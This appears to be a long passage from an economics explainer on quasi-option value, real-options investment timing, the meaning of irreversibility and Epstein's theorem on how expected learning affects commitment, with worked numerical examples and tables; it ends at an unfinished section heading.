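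The result changes if the best sites bring in most of the early benefit. Suppose developing a share d₁ of the tract brings 30d₁ − 20d₁² in period 1, which is still 10 for the whole tract, and the period-2 payoffs are proportional to the land developed by then. Without learning, the planner should develop three quarters of the tract now. With learning, the expected loss from bad news reduces the payoff by a further 20d₁, and the best share is one quarter. Expecting news still makes her more cautious, but full preservation is no longer the best policy, because it is worth 24 and developing a quarter is worth 25.25.

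Quasi-option value is also harder to define in this setting because the gain from learning and the shadow tax are no longer the same number, as they were in the all-or-nothing case. The gain from learning is now 20(1 − d₁), so it depends on how much land she has already developed. It is 20 if she has developed nothing, 15 at the best share of one quarter, and zero if she has developed everything. The shadow tax, which would lead an analyst who ignores learning to the right choice, is still 20 for the whole tract, charged in proportion to the share developed.

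Hanemann concluded that some of his findings need to be modified when the level of development can vary continuously. According to Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper, Hanemann thought quasi-option value was not well defined in that setting because it splits into two quantities. Graham-Tomasi thought both were useful, and proposed keeping the name quasi-option value for the gain and calling the other a quasi-option tax. He also proved that, in a model with diminishing returns and the same benefit function in both periods, a planner who expects perfect information never develops more in the first period than one who expects no information.

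That proof covers one class of models. Fisher and Hanemann claim the general result only for the choice between full development and none. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say the 1974 theorems cover either all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. They argue, against several earlier papers, that the effect also holds widely outside those cases, though they accept that it has real exceptions.

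## How does quasi-option value differ from other option values?

Economists use "option value" for several quantities, which can differ for the same decision. In the worked example, developing the land now is worth 14, and preserving it is worth 24 with learning and 4 without. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of preserving, which is 20. A financial economist would instead compare preserving with learning to developing now, and put the option value of waiting at 10. The oldest meaning, which developed from Weisbrod's example of a park, does not involve learning.

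### The premium for future access

After Weisbrod, economists tried to define what a possible future visitor to a park is paying for. The option price is the most she would pay now for guaranteed access, before she knows whether she will want it. Her expected consumer surplus is the average, over the possible outcomes, of what access would be worth to her minus any charge. Option value in this older sense is the option price minus the expected surplus. Analysts usually measure only the expected surplus, which would undervalue parks if option value were always positive.

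In 1971, Charles Cicchetti and A. Myrick Freeman concluded that option value could never be negative. Schmalensee (1972), in *Option demand and consumer's surplus*, found that it could be positive or negative, depending on people's preferences and circumstances. Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, tried to reconcile the two results. Bishop (1982) also found that option value could be positive or negative for someone who dislikes risk.

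Some invented figures show why. Suppose a woman has 100, and her wellbeing is the square root of her wealth, which makes her averse to risk. There is an even chance that she will fall ill, which would leave her as badly off as if she had only 36. A drug from a forest plant would cure her. Once ill, she would pay up to 64 for it, so her expected surplus is 32. But she would pay up to 36 in advance to be sure of getting the drug, because

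√(100 − 36) = 8 = ½√100 + ½√36.

Her option value is 4. The payment works like insurance, since it protects her in the case where she would be worst off.

Now take a man with the same attitude to risk who has 64. There is an even chance that he will become a keen hiker, and access to a wilderness would then be worth as much to him as another 64. His expected surplus is also 32, but he would pay only 28 in advance, because

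½√(64 − 28 + 64) + ½√(64 − 28) = 8 = √64.

His option value is −4. He is buying a gamble, and if he never takes up hiking he has lost his money.

The OECD points out that analysts cannot estimate this kind of option value without knowing people's utility functions, and that leaving it out does not seem to cause major errors in practice.

If either person were risk-neutral, the option price would equal the expected surplus of 32 and option value would be zero. Quasi-option value is 20 even for a risk-neutral planner, and it is never negative. Fisher also calls the older concept static. The woman and the hiker each pay once and then see what happens, whereas quasi-option value arises because the planner can use what she has learned to make a second decision.

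### What the news itself is worth

The value of information is how much the best expected payoff rises when information will arrive, if the decision-maker is free to make any first choice. In the land example, the planner's best expected payoff is 24 with news and 14 without it, so the news is worth 10 and she should pay no more than that for the study. Quasi-option value is larger, at 20, because it compares 24 with the value of preserving without news. That value is 4, and she would not have chosen to preserve without news.

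Hanemann showed that the value of information cannot exceed quasi-option value when the choice is all or nothing. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) sets out his argument case by case. If the planner would preserve the land now even if no news were coming, the two values are equal. If she would develop it now even with news on the way, the news is worth nothing to her. If the prospect of news changes her decision, the value of the news is quasi-option value minus what she would lose by preserving instead of developing if no news were coming. Here that is 20 − (14 − 4) = 10.

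### The value of waiting to invest

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised the financial version of option value in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treat an investment opportunity like a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The holder uses the right if the share price goes up and lets it lapse if the price goes down.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs 800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 100 this year. From next year the price will be either 150 or 50 for good, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now is worth

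1,100 − 800 = 300.

Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth

½ × (1,650 − 800) / 1.1 ≈ 386.

If the firm had to decide now or never, it would build and gain 300. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the extra 86 it gains from being able to postpone.

News rarely comes all at once like this. McDonald and Siegel modelled a firm that can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project worth V, where V moves up and down at random. The firm can see what the project is worth today but never learns what it will be worth later. It should invest once V reaches the threshold

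V* = I·β/(β − 1),

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from the finished project as a share of its value, which the firm gives up while it waits. (This β has nothing to do with the discount factor in Traeger's example.)

While the firm waits, its right to invest is worth aV^β, where a is a constant, so the right's value rises by about β per cent when V rises by 1 per cent. At the threshold V*, the right must be worth what the firm would get by investing, so aV*^β = V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate as V increases there, or the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. This gives βaV*^(β−1) = 1. Together, these conditions give β(V* − I) = V*, which rearranges to the threshold formula.

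With Pindyck's figures of 4 per cent for both the interest rate and the payout rate and 20 per cent for volatility,

β = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/0.04) = 2, so V* = 2I.

The firm should invest only if the project is worth at least twice its cost, I. If the project is worth one and a half times its cost, investing now brings a profit of 0.5I, but the right to invest later is worth about 0.56I.

The factor of two depends heavily on these figures. If volatility is 30 per cent, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. If the payout rate is 8 per cent instead, the threshold drops to about 1.4 times the cost, because waiting costs the firm more income. The formula also assumes the opportunity never expires. Pindyck notes that the ordinary net present value rule matters more when a firm has little time to wait, for example because a patent is about to expire or a rival may enter first.

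### Why only bad news counts

Bernanke (1980) showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that an investor should commit now only if waiting would cost more than the expected loss from committing too early. That expected loss is the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the average loss if it does.

In the land example, the planner should wait because delay gives up an early benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20 from developing by mistake. If good news would bring a gain of 400 instead of 40, developing now is worth 230 and waiting is worth 240, so waiting is still better by 10. If the gain is 40 again but bad news would mean a loss of only 20 instead of 50, the expected loss from a mistake falls to 8. The planner should then develop at once, because that is worth 26 and waiting is worth 24.

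According to the "bad news principle" of Bernanke's 1983 article, the profits that follow good news do not affect whether it is better to invest early or wait. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that an investor collects these profits either way, so they raise the value of both choices equally.

The examples also illustrate Bernanke's warning that net present value is an unreliable guide to timing. The planner should put off a project worth 230 and go ahead with one worth 26. Maoz also concludes that a regulatory rule that cuts only the profits a firm would earn above its investment threshold makes the project less valuable but does not change when the firm should invest.

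In Pindyck's factory example, if the news is bad, the firm has paid 800 for a factory worth 550. This loss of 250 has a 50% chance of occurring a year from now, so its expected present value is 113.6. Waiting costs the firm 100 in lost sales but saves it 72.7 because it pays for the factory a year later. Subtracting the net cost of delay, 27.3, from 113.6 gives an option value of about 86.

### Are the environmental and financial values the same?

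The factory's quasi-option value is the expected mistake of 113.6. It differs from the Dixit–Pindyck value of 86 because it leaves out the cost of delay. Fisher nevertheless argued, in a 1997 working paper published in a journal in 2000, that the two concepts were formally equivalent. He wanted environmental economists to be able to use results from the much larger literature on investment.

Fisher put the payoffs from the land problem into Dixit and Pindyck's formula. With the figures from the worked example, this gives

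max{14, 24} − max{14, 4}.

He then cancelled the terms that appear in both halves, which in this example is the 14, and got a quasi-option value of 24 − 4 = 20. But the larger number is 24 in the first half and 14 in the second, so the correct answer is 24 − 14 = 10. The cancellation works only if the planner would preserve the land now both with and without news.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's claim. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from delaying the decision when no new information will arrive. In the land example, the pure postponement value is 4 − 14 = −10. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 20 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 10.

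Aslaksen and Synnestvedt thought that Fisher had overlooked the case where a planner without news would develop at once, and that Mensink and Requate had overlooked the case where she would wait, in which the two values can be equal. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

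Traeger gave a relation that covers every case in the two-period model:

DPOV = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{V̂(0) − V̂(1), 0}.

DPOV is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, QOV is quasi-option value, SOV is the simple option value, and NPV is the net present value of developing now instead of never. For the land, the formula gives 20 + 4 − 14 = 10. The last term is zero whenever waiting is at least as good as developing now. Otherwise it keeps the option value from going below zero, since nobody has to use an option to postpone.

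The three measures respond differently when the early benefit of developing changes and everything else stays the same.

| Early benefit | Value of developing now | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Dixit–Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 29 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, developing early costs 2 instead of bringing a benefit. A planner who must develop now or never would still develop, for a total of 2, but she could get 4 by postponing, even without news. The Dixit–Pindyck value includes this extra 2, so it is larger than quasi-option value.

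The 2015 finance paper takes cases like this as proof that Hanemann was wrong about the value of information, because it equates his measure with the Dixit–Pindyck value. But Hanemann also lets a planner who gets no news postpone. On his definition, the news is worth 20 in the first row, which does not exceed quasi-option value.

### Which figure belongs in a cost-benefit analysis?

The right correction depends on what the analyst has already counted. An analyst who has allowed for developing later, but not for new information, should add the quasi-option value of 20 to the value of preservation. One who has compared developing now only with never developing should subtract 24, which includes both the quasi-option value and the simple option value, from the net present value of 14. In both cases, waiting is worth 10 more than developing now.

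The Dixit–Pindyck value of 10 is already the net advantage of waiting, so Traeger's rule is to postpone whenever this value is positive. Subtracting the 10 from the 14 would leave 4, which would wrongly support approving the development. Confusion is more likely because Pindyck also treats the whole value of the right to invest as a cost of investing. In his example that value is 386, which brings the full cost of the factory to 1,186, more than the 1,100 it is worth.

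An analyst who has already allowed for learning should not add quasi-option value again. Adding another 20 would raise the value of preservation from 24 to 44, and the early benefit needed to justify development from the correct threshold of 20 to 40.

The finance paper recommends using only the Dixit–Pindyck value in applied work, because quasi-option value can't settle a decision without a correction. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is a simpler decision rule, but thinks the other two values explain the trade-off better because they show separately what the planner gains from learning and what she would get by waiting without learning.

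The OECD says quasi-option value is not a component of total economic value, the sum of the values people place on a resource. It advises setting out the choices in a decision tree and developing now only if that is better than waiting. It also thinks the size of quasi-option value matters less than whether allowing for delay changes the decision.

The decision tree is sound, but the OECD's terminology is confusing. It defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, either developing now or preserving for ever. This is the Dixit–Pindyck value. The OECD cites Traeger for the difference between the two values, yet concludes that economists came to recognise them as the same. With the land figures, its formula gives 24 − 14 = 10. If an official subtracted that 10 from the value of developing to correct an analysis without learning, developing would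 appear to be worth 14 − 10 = 4, the same as preserving, although waiting is clearly better.

Survey data can also lead to double counting. According to the OECD, Zhao and Kling (2009) reasoned that people will offer less for an environmental improvement now if they could learn more about it by waiting. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) tested this by asking 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated that the cost of committing early was more than 75 per cent of what people would pay on average. The sample was small, but if respondents do allow for lost flexibility in their answers, an analyst who deducts it separately will count it twice.

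## What makes a decision irreversible?

The land example assumes that nobody can undo development. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, considers the objection that nobody can undo anything. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that afternoon cannot be recovered, and a couple who spend July in Greece cannot spend that July anywhere else. Delaying an oil project in Alaska for five years also causes a permanent loss, because nobody will have the oil during those years. If "irreversible" covers all these cases, it does not distinguish felling a forest from playing tennis.

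An action is irreversible if it leaves fewer or costlier options later than some alternative would. Neither working nor taking the time off would save Jones's afternoon for tomorrow, so losing it doesn't make either choice irreversible. Felling a forest is irreversible because the planner can't get the forest back, whereas preserving it would let her fell it next year. The five years without Alaskan oil still count, but as a cost of waiting, like the early benefit of 10 that the planner gives up by preserving her land.

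Natural scientists use "irreversible" more loosely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) examined 91 articles that relied on one or both concepts, and about three quarters of them gave no definition. Some researchers mean a final event such as extinction, while others mean a change that will outlast the period people care about, which may be decades for a government and millennia for a geologist.

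The IPCC's fifth assessment defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery would take much longer than the change itself had taken. Its sixth assessment defined a change as irreversible if natural recovery would take much longer than the timescale of interest. For example, a lake that silts up over 500 years and would take another 500 to clear is reversible under the fifth assessment's definition, but irreversible under the sixth's if the timescale of interest is 50 years.

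Both definitions consider only natural recovery, whereas economists also consider what people could repair and at what cost. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes economic, thermodynamic and medical senses of the word. After discussions with Manson, the legal scholar J. B. Ruhl argued in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance* (2007) that irreversibility in practice is a matter of degree and depends on how hard it is to return to roughly the earlier path. In Ruhl's view, it is neither good nor bad in itself.

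### What it costs to go back

The simplest models treat irreversibility as a strict constraint, under which the area of developed land can grow but never shrink. A cost of reversal is more realistic and allows for degrees. Let Q(m) be the probability that the planner hears message m. Let L(m) be how much better off she would then be if the land were still wild, or zero if she is glad to have developed it. If she can restore the land at a cost of c, the expected cost of not being able to go back for free is

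Σ Q(m) × min{c, L(m)}.

After each message, the decision maker bears either the cost of restoration, c, or the loss from leaving things as they are, whichever is smaller. Under the strict irreversibility constraint, c is infinite, so she always bears the loss.

With perfect news, the formula reproduces the original example's results. Learning favours preservation by 20 under the strict constraint, and by 0.4c if the restoration cost c is less than 50.

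Cheap restoration can even make learning favour development. Swap the odds, so that development gains 40 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 with probability 0.6. Let the early benefit be 8 and restoration cost 10. A planner who develops and hears nothing expects to lose 14 in period 2, so she pays 10 to restore the land and ends up with −2. She does better to preserve it. A planner who expects perfect news would pay the 10 only if the news is bad, so developing now is worth

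8 + 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 18,

compared with 0.4 × 40 = 16 for preserving. She develops because she expects to learn. If restoration were impossible, both planners would preserve.

Mäler's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002) likewise found no general rule for a planner who can develop any amount of land and restore it at a constant cost per unit. Often, though, the last part of a repair is the hardest. Eckerström Liedholm's *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* gives the example of spilled flour, most of which is easy to sweep up, although nobody will ever find the last speck. The chance of a complete reversal is therefore a poor measure of how reversible something is. Suppose instead that marginal restoration costs start at zero and rise smoothly. Expected learning then favours less development if marginal costs and benefits are both linear.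 Mäler claims that this holds for any smoothly rising marginal costs, but it can fail if they rise quickly and then level off, which is almost the constant-cost case again.

Even a small loss on reversal can matter a great deal to someone who may have to reverse many times. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, model a plant that its owner can open and close as often as she likes while the price of its output moves at random. Each time she closes it, she recovers a fixed share of what it cost to open. Suppose the plant costs 100, never wears out and has no running costs. With the interest rate, payout rate and volatility from Pindyck's example (4, 4 and 20 per cent), their equations give these thresholds for yearly revenue:

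| Share of cost recovered | Open at | Close at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 8.0 | Never |

If the owner can recover the full 100, she only has to check whether this year's revenue covers the interest on it, and volatility makes no difference. Losing just 1 per cent raises the opening threshold by more than a fifth. Without a gap between the thresholds, she would keep opening and closing the plant as revenue hovered around 4, losing a little each time. Davis and Cairns conclude that slightly irreversible investments are much more like completely irreversible ones than like fully reversible ones.

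### Losses that nothing can replace

People who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean, according to Sunstein, that the species was unique and that people do not value it the way they value money. They are rarely thinking about options. Sunstein calls such losses incommensurable. They are not infinitely bad, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect a beach or visit a friend. Mäler doubts infinite values for a similar reason. If no sum could compensate someone for lung cancer, the smallest risk of it would have an infinite expected cost, yet smokers accept that risk.

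Sunstein distinguishes this from the economists' conception of irreversibility as a lost option. He also discusses the simpler idea that permanence makes a harm more serious. For example, air pollution that kills 200 people is worse than air pollution that makes 200 people ill for a week.

Uniqueness and seriousness don't create quasi-option value by themselves. Suppose a planner knows that a road would destroy a unique valley and that the road isn't worth it. She has a strong reason to refuse, but no study could improve her decision, so quasi-option value is zero. Office computers are neither unique nor precious, but a firm that buys them can't resell them at full price, so it has a reason to wait if it may soon learn that it doesn't need them.

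Uniqueness can still affect quasi-option value. It increases the loss after bad news, and it often rules out repair because there is no substitute to buy. But an analyst who has already valued the harm as permanent and unique should not add a further charge for irreversibility on those grounds.

American law contains both ideas. In 1987 the Supreme Court focused on the kind of harm and how long it lasts, writing that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages and is often permanent". The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their projects, is closer to the economic conception. An agency must describe any irreversible commitment of resources, and the courts want it to do so beforehand, while the information can still change the decision.

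### Five cases

| Decision | What people lose | For how long | Cost of getting it back | Who might want it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felling an old forest | Habitat and ancient trees | Centuries | Replanting is affordable, but money can't buy age | A government that learns the habitat was valuable |
| Letting a species die out | The species and its possible uses | For ever, unless technology changes | No proven method | Breeders who learn it carried a useful trait |
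| Building a power plant | Most of the money spent | For good | Resale or scrap recovers a part | An owner who sees demand collapse |
| Withdrawing a drug from sale | A treatment | Until regulators readmit it | Usually modest | Patients, if the evidence against it proves wrong |
| Publishing a secret | Control over who knows it | Until it is out of date or others find it | Usually impossible to meet | The owner, if someone misuses it |

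Whether the loss of the forest is irreversible depends on what people valued about it. Replanting would restore most of the timber and shade within decades, but not the value people placed on a forest nobody had ever touched. Sunstein cites a similar argument that an artificial watercourse can't replace a wild river, because people value the wild river for its origins and history.

Extinction looks like the clearest case of an irreversible loss, though Buhr and colleagues point out that some people developing "de-extinction" technologies claim they will be able to reverse it. If one of these methods worked, extinction would become reversible at a very high cost, but a planner choosing today can't count on that.

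The owner of a power plant can switch it off any day, so the decision to run it is reversible even though the money spent on it can't be recovered. Money spent on preventing harm can be just as hard to recover. Officials may also be reluctant to reverse a decision even when they can. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that officials are less likely to tear down a project once it is nearly complete. He therefore thought courts should consider halting construction when an agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. On this view, a project becomes harder to reverse in practice as building goes on, even if demolition stays cheap.

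Regulators can readmit a drug they have withdrawn, but they can't undo the injuries it caused. The risk of such injuries is a reason to wait for more evidence only if the patient can still benefit from the drug later. A patient with a mild chronic condition can wait a year for the results of a trial before deciding. A patient with a dangerous infection must decide now because she can't postpone treatment until next year. She weighs the probability and severity of injury against the drug's benefits, but the risk of injury doesn't give her a reason to wait, even if the injury would be permanent.

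Publishing a secret is irreversible, while keeping it leaves the owner free to publish later. The same is true of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But if a rival is about to publish the same discovery, going first gives up only a few weeks of secrecy. Some secrets are also easy to replace, such as a stolen password, which its owner can change in a minute even though the thief still knows the old one.

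### When nobody knows whether a change is reversible

Planners often don't know whether they could reverse a decision. In the original land example, suppose restoration is free if it works but turns out to be impossible with probability p. Developing now is worth 34 − 20p and waiting is worth 24, so the planner should develop now only if p is less than one half.

Mäler proved a more general result for concave benefits, where each further unit of development adds less benefit than the last. As the probability of irreversibility rises from zero to one, the best amount of development falls from the amount that is right for a reversible change to the amount that is right for an irreversible one. This holds even if no new information arrives, because a planner may want less development later as conditions change, and she might be unable to undo what she built.

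It may be worth testing restoration before deciding whether to develop. If the probability p that restoration fails is 0.6, the planner should wait, which is worth 24. But suppose she could first learn whether restoration works by trying it on a small plot. She would develop if it worked and wait if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 24 = 28. She should therefore pay up to 28 − 24 = 4 for the trial.

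Such a trial isn't always possible. Buhr and colleagues quote researchers who found that, without prior knowledge of a system, the only way to tell whether it has passed a tipping point is generally to remove the pressure and see whether it recovers. By then it may be too late. They also quote the climate scientist Tim Lenton, who warns that a change can be reversible in principle but not in practice.

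### Would anyone want to go back?

Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but as Sunstein says, that is no reason to take special precautions against losing one. Very few patients will later learn anything that makes them want the tooth back. For the rest, L(m) in the formula above is zero for every message, so irreversibility causes no loss, even though c is infinite.

Buhr and colleagues quote a maxim that includes this condition, in which the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston wrote that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that they cannot, "if we later wish, put it back as it was". Someone may come to wish this without learning anything new, as the planner does in the Hells Canyon model. But when values are stable and development looks worthwhile on average, only new evidence could change her mind.

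The evidence also has to be good enough to change her decision. If the only study she expects is too unreliable to do that, irreversibility gives her no reason to wait, even though the development is permanent and may turn out badly.

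## When does the prospect of learning favour keeping options open?

The results of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry cover a planner who must develop all of her land or none of it. Most real decisions are about degree, such as how much forest to clear or how much of a chemical to allow. Studies also vary in how informative they are, from barely informative to almost conclusive. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how the prospect of more informative news changes the best choice today. He found a general test, which shows that learning can favour either more commitment or less.

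### Which test is more informative?

Epstein compared sources of information using a criterion that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. Under this criterion, one source is better than another if it is better for every possible decision.

Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Test A is right 90 per cent of the time, whether she is ill or healthy, so it moves her probability of illness to either 90 or 10 per cent. Test B is also right equally often in both cases, but only 70 per cent of the time, so it moves the probability to 70 or 30 per cent. Both pairs average 50 per cent, but A's is more widely spread, which makes A more informative in Blackwell's ranking.

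Reversing one in four of test A's results at random would turn it into test B, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Test A is therefore also better by Graham-Tomasi's definition, which is based on added noise. Blackwell proved that the two ways of ranking always agree.

Many tests can't be ranked in this way. Test C detects every case of the disease but also gives a positive result for 40 per cent of healthy people. A negative result from C lowers the probability of illness to zero, and a positive one raises it to about 71 per cent. A surgeon who operates only if the probability is above 80 per cent needs test A, because even a positive result from C wouldn't meet that threshold. Test C is more useful to a doctor who sends patients home only if the probability is below 5 per cent, since no result from A lowers it that far. Neither test is better for everyone, so Epstein's theorem can't be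 used to compare what people should do while they wait for one or the other.

The theorem uses the ranking in a mathematical form. A function is convex if its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, and concave if it never falls below one. Spreading beliefs more widely around the same mean never lowers the average of a convex function and never raises the average of a concave one. For example, squaring is convex, and the squares of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.41, while those of 0.7 and 0.3 average 0.29.

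### Epstein's theorem

Let x be the first choice, such as the share of a tract to develop now, and let u(x) be its immediate benefit. The decision-maker then hears some news and holds a new belief π. J(x, π) is the best future payoff she can expect from that point on. Before the news, she chooses x to maximise

u(x) + E[J(x, π)].

J_x is the marginal value of x for the future, meaning how much J changes if she chooses slightly more x today. Epstein's theorem has two parts:

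- If J_x is concave in π, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If J_x is convex in π, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.

The proof is short. Suppose J_x is concave, and let x* be the best choice when the better information is on its way. At x*, a little more x brings no further gain, so

u′(x*) + E[J_x(x*, π)] = 0.

Now replace the better information with worse information. Later beliefs will be less spread out, so the average of the concave function J_x stays the same or goes up. The left-hand side is now zero or positive, which means that the best choice with worse information cannot be below x*. If J_x is convex, the same argument works in reverse. (Epstein assumes diminishing returns, so that the total payoff has a single peak.)

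The earlier example of a partly developed tract is a simple application. Suppose the planner develops a share d now, and p is her later belief that development will gain 40 instead of losing 50. Developing the whole tract would then bring 90p − 50 on average. If the news makes this average positive, the planner will develop the rest anyway, so it makes no difference to her future how much she has already developed. If the average is negative, she is stuck with the loss on whatever she has developed. The marginal value is therefore

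J_d = min{0, 90p − 50}.

Its graph rises in a straight line to zero and then stays flat, which makes it concave, so better news means less development now. For example, the best share to develop now is 75 per cent with no news, 36 per cent with a study that is right nine times out of ten, and 25 per cent with perfect news.

Epstein applies the same reasoning to a planner who paves farmland to build highways. He points out that losing information by merging two reports does not change her best choice today if both reports would have led her to build more, or if both would have made her regret what she had built. Her best choice can change only if the merged reports are of different kinds.

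### An exception with several peaks

In these examples, today's choice affects the future only by limiting what the planner can do later. Freixas and Laffont (1984) studied this kind of problem in *On the Irreversibility Effect*. According to Narain and colleagues, Freixas and Laffont proved that expected learning favours keeping more options open if the total payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as the first choice increases.

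Freixas and Laffont also constructed a case where the prospect of learning doesn't favour keeping options open. A planner sets aside some units of a resource and can later use any number of them. The first 7.9 units or so cost nothing to set aside, and each further unit costs 1.25. In one of two equally likely states, every unit she uses is worth 2. In the other, the benefit of using y units is 1 − cos y, which rises and falls, peaking at about 3.1 units and again at about 9.4.

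In this example, she keeps fewer options open if she expects to learn the state before deciding how much to use. She should then set aside 7.9 units, because in the state with waves she can stop at the first peak. If she won't learn the state, she does best to use everything she has set aside, and she should set aside about 8.9 units to get closer to the second peak.

Narain and colleagues consider the example unusual because economists rarely think that benefits rise and fall in this way. They add that the example shows that the effect can fail when there are several peaks, not that it must.

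### Why there is often no clear answer

A much more ordinary change, the possibility of repair, can also make the direction unclear. Suppose the planner can restore all of her developed land at a cost of 10, and the chance of a gain is now 50 per cent. Having developed the land then costs her at most 10 in the future, so the marginal value becomes

J_d = min{0, max{90p − 50, −10}}.

Its graph is flat at −10, rises, and then is flat again at zero, so it is neither concave nor convex. In this case, the effect of learning depends on the kind of news.

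Without new information, developing the land now would cost her 5 on average in the future, so she should develop now only if the early benefit is more than 5. Suppose a study has a 1 in 11 chance of showing that development is certain to lose money, and otherwise raises the chance of a gain to 55 per cent. If she has developed, she can restore the land after the bad report. If she has preserved it, the study is useless to her because neither report would lead her to develop. The study therefore lowers the expected future cost of having developed from 5 to about 1.4, so the prospect of it favours developing now.

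Another study has a 1 in 11 chance of showing that development will succeed, and otherwise lowers the chance of a gain to 45 per cent. It is useful only if she has preserved the land, because only then can she develop it after a good result. The expected future cost of having developed early rises to about 8.6, so the prospect of this study favours preservation.

Epstein proved that when J_x is neither concave nor convex, learning raises the best x for some beliefs and sources of news and lowers it for others.

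His condition is also hard to check in practice. J already includes the best response to each piece of news, so the curvature of J_x often depends on third derivatives of the original payoffs. An analyst may know that each extra hectare brings less benefit than the last, but is unlikely to know whether that decline is speeding up or slowing down.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, worked out which payoff functions give a definite answer for every belief and source of news. They found few and concluded that "ambiguity is the rule". Even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest model, replacing the strict limit on replanting with smoothly rising costs makes the direction of the effect uncertain. For a pollutant that accumulates, Gollier and colleagues found that the direction depends on attitudes to risk. Ulph and Ulph (1997) and Kolstad (1996) studied climate models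 in which learning can justify higher emissions today.

### Learning can raise or lower saving

Epstein uses an example about saving to show that the prospect of learning can favour or count against keeping options open. A person has some wealth to spend over three periods. Her savings earn a known return in the first period and an uncertain one in the second, and she may learn something about the uncertain return before she decides how much to keep invested. Spending is irreversible, so saving more keeps more options open.

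The saver's relative risk aversion, a number that measures how much she dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of her wealth, is constant. Epstein found that expecting better information raises her saving if this number is below 1, lowers it if it is above 1, and has no effect if it is exactly 1.

As an invented example, suppose she has 100 and values all three periods equally. Her savings keep their value in the first period, then are equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter in the second. The best amount for her to save in the first period is as follows.

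| Relative risk aversion | No news about the return | Perfect news about the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

News lets her invest when the return is high and spend when it is low, which is a reason to save more. But it also makes her better off in the future, so she can afford to spend more today. The second effect is stronger when she strongly prefers steady consumption.

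In Epstein's model, a single parameter sets both a person's dislike of risk and their reluctance to shift consumption between periods. Narain and colleagues used more general preferences to separate the two, then compared simulations with no learning and with perfect learning. However much people disliked risk, learning lowered saving only when they were reluctant to shift consumption over time (an elasticity of intertemporal substitution below 1).

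Narain and colleagues regard this exception as a special case because analysts usually just add up an investment's discounted benefits over time. That method is reasonable for a dam, but less so for a policy that could leave people poor for several years, since they can't easily make up for those years later.

### When today's choice changes later payoffs

A saver's first choice changes how much she has to spend later. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows more about the price of its product. It can't change the number of machines in the meantime. That number affects how productive the workers will be, but not how many the firm can hire.

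Suppose output is K^(1/4) × L^(1/2), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, and the price is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A firm that will learn the price before hiring should buy about 56 per cent more machines than one that won't, because it can hire many workers and use the machines intensively if the price is high, and hire few if it is low.

The firm that expects no news cares only about the average price of 2, so it would buy the same number of machines if the price were certain to be 2. The better-informed firm buys more because the price is uncertain. Epstein concluded that the effect of greater uncertainty depends on whether people expect to resolve it before they act, and can differ from the effect of learning sooner.

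With other production functions, expected learning can reduce the number of machines. In a standard family of these functions, this happens if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily workers can replace machines, is greater than 1/(1 − μ). The parameter μ measures returns to scale, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^μ. In the example, the elasticity is 1 and μ is 0.75, so the elasticity would have to be above 4 for expected learning to reduce the number of machines.

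### What counts as flexible?

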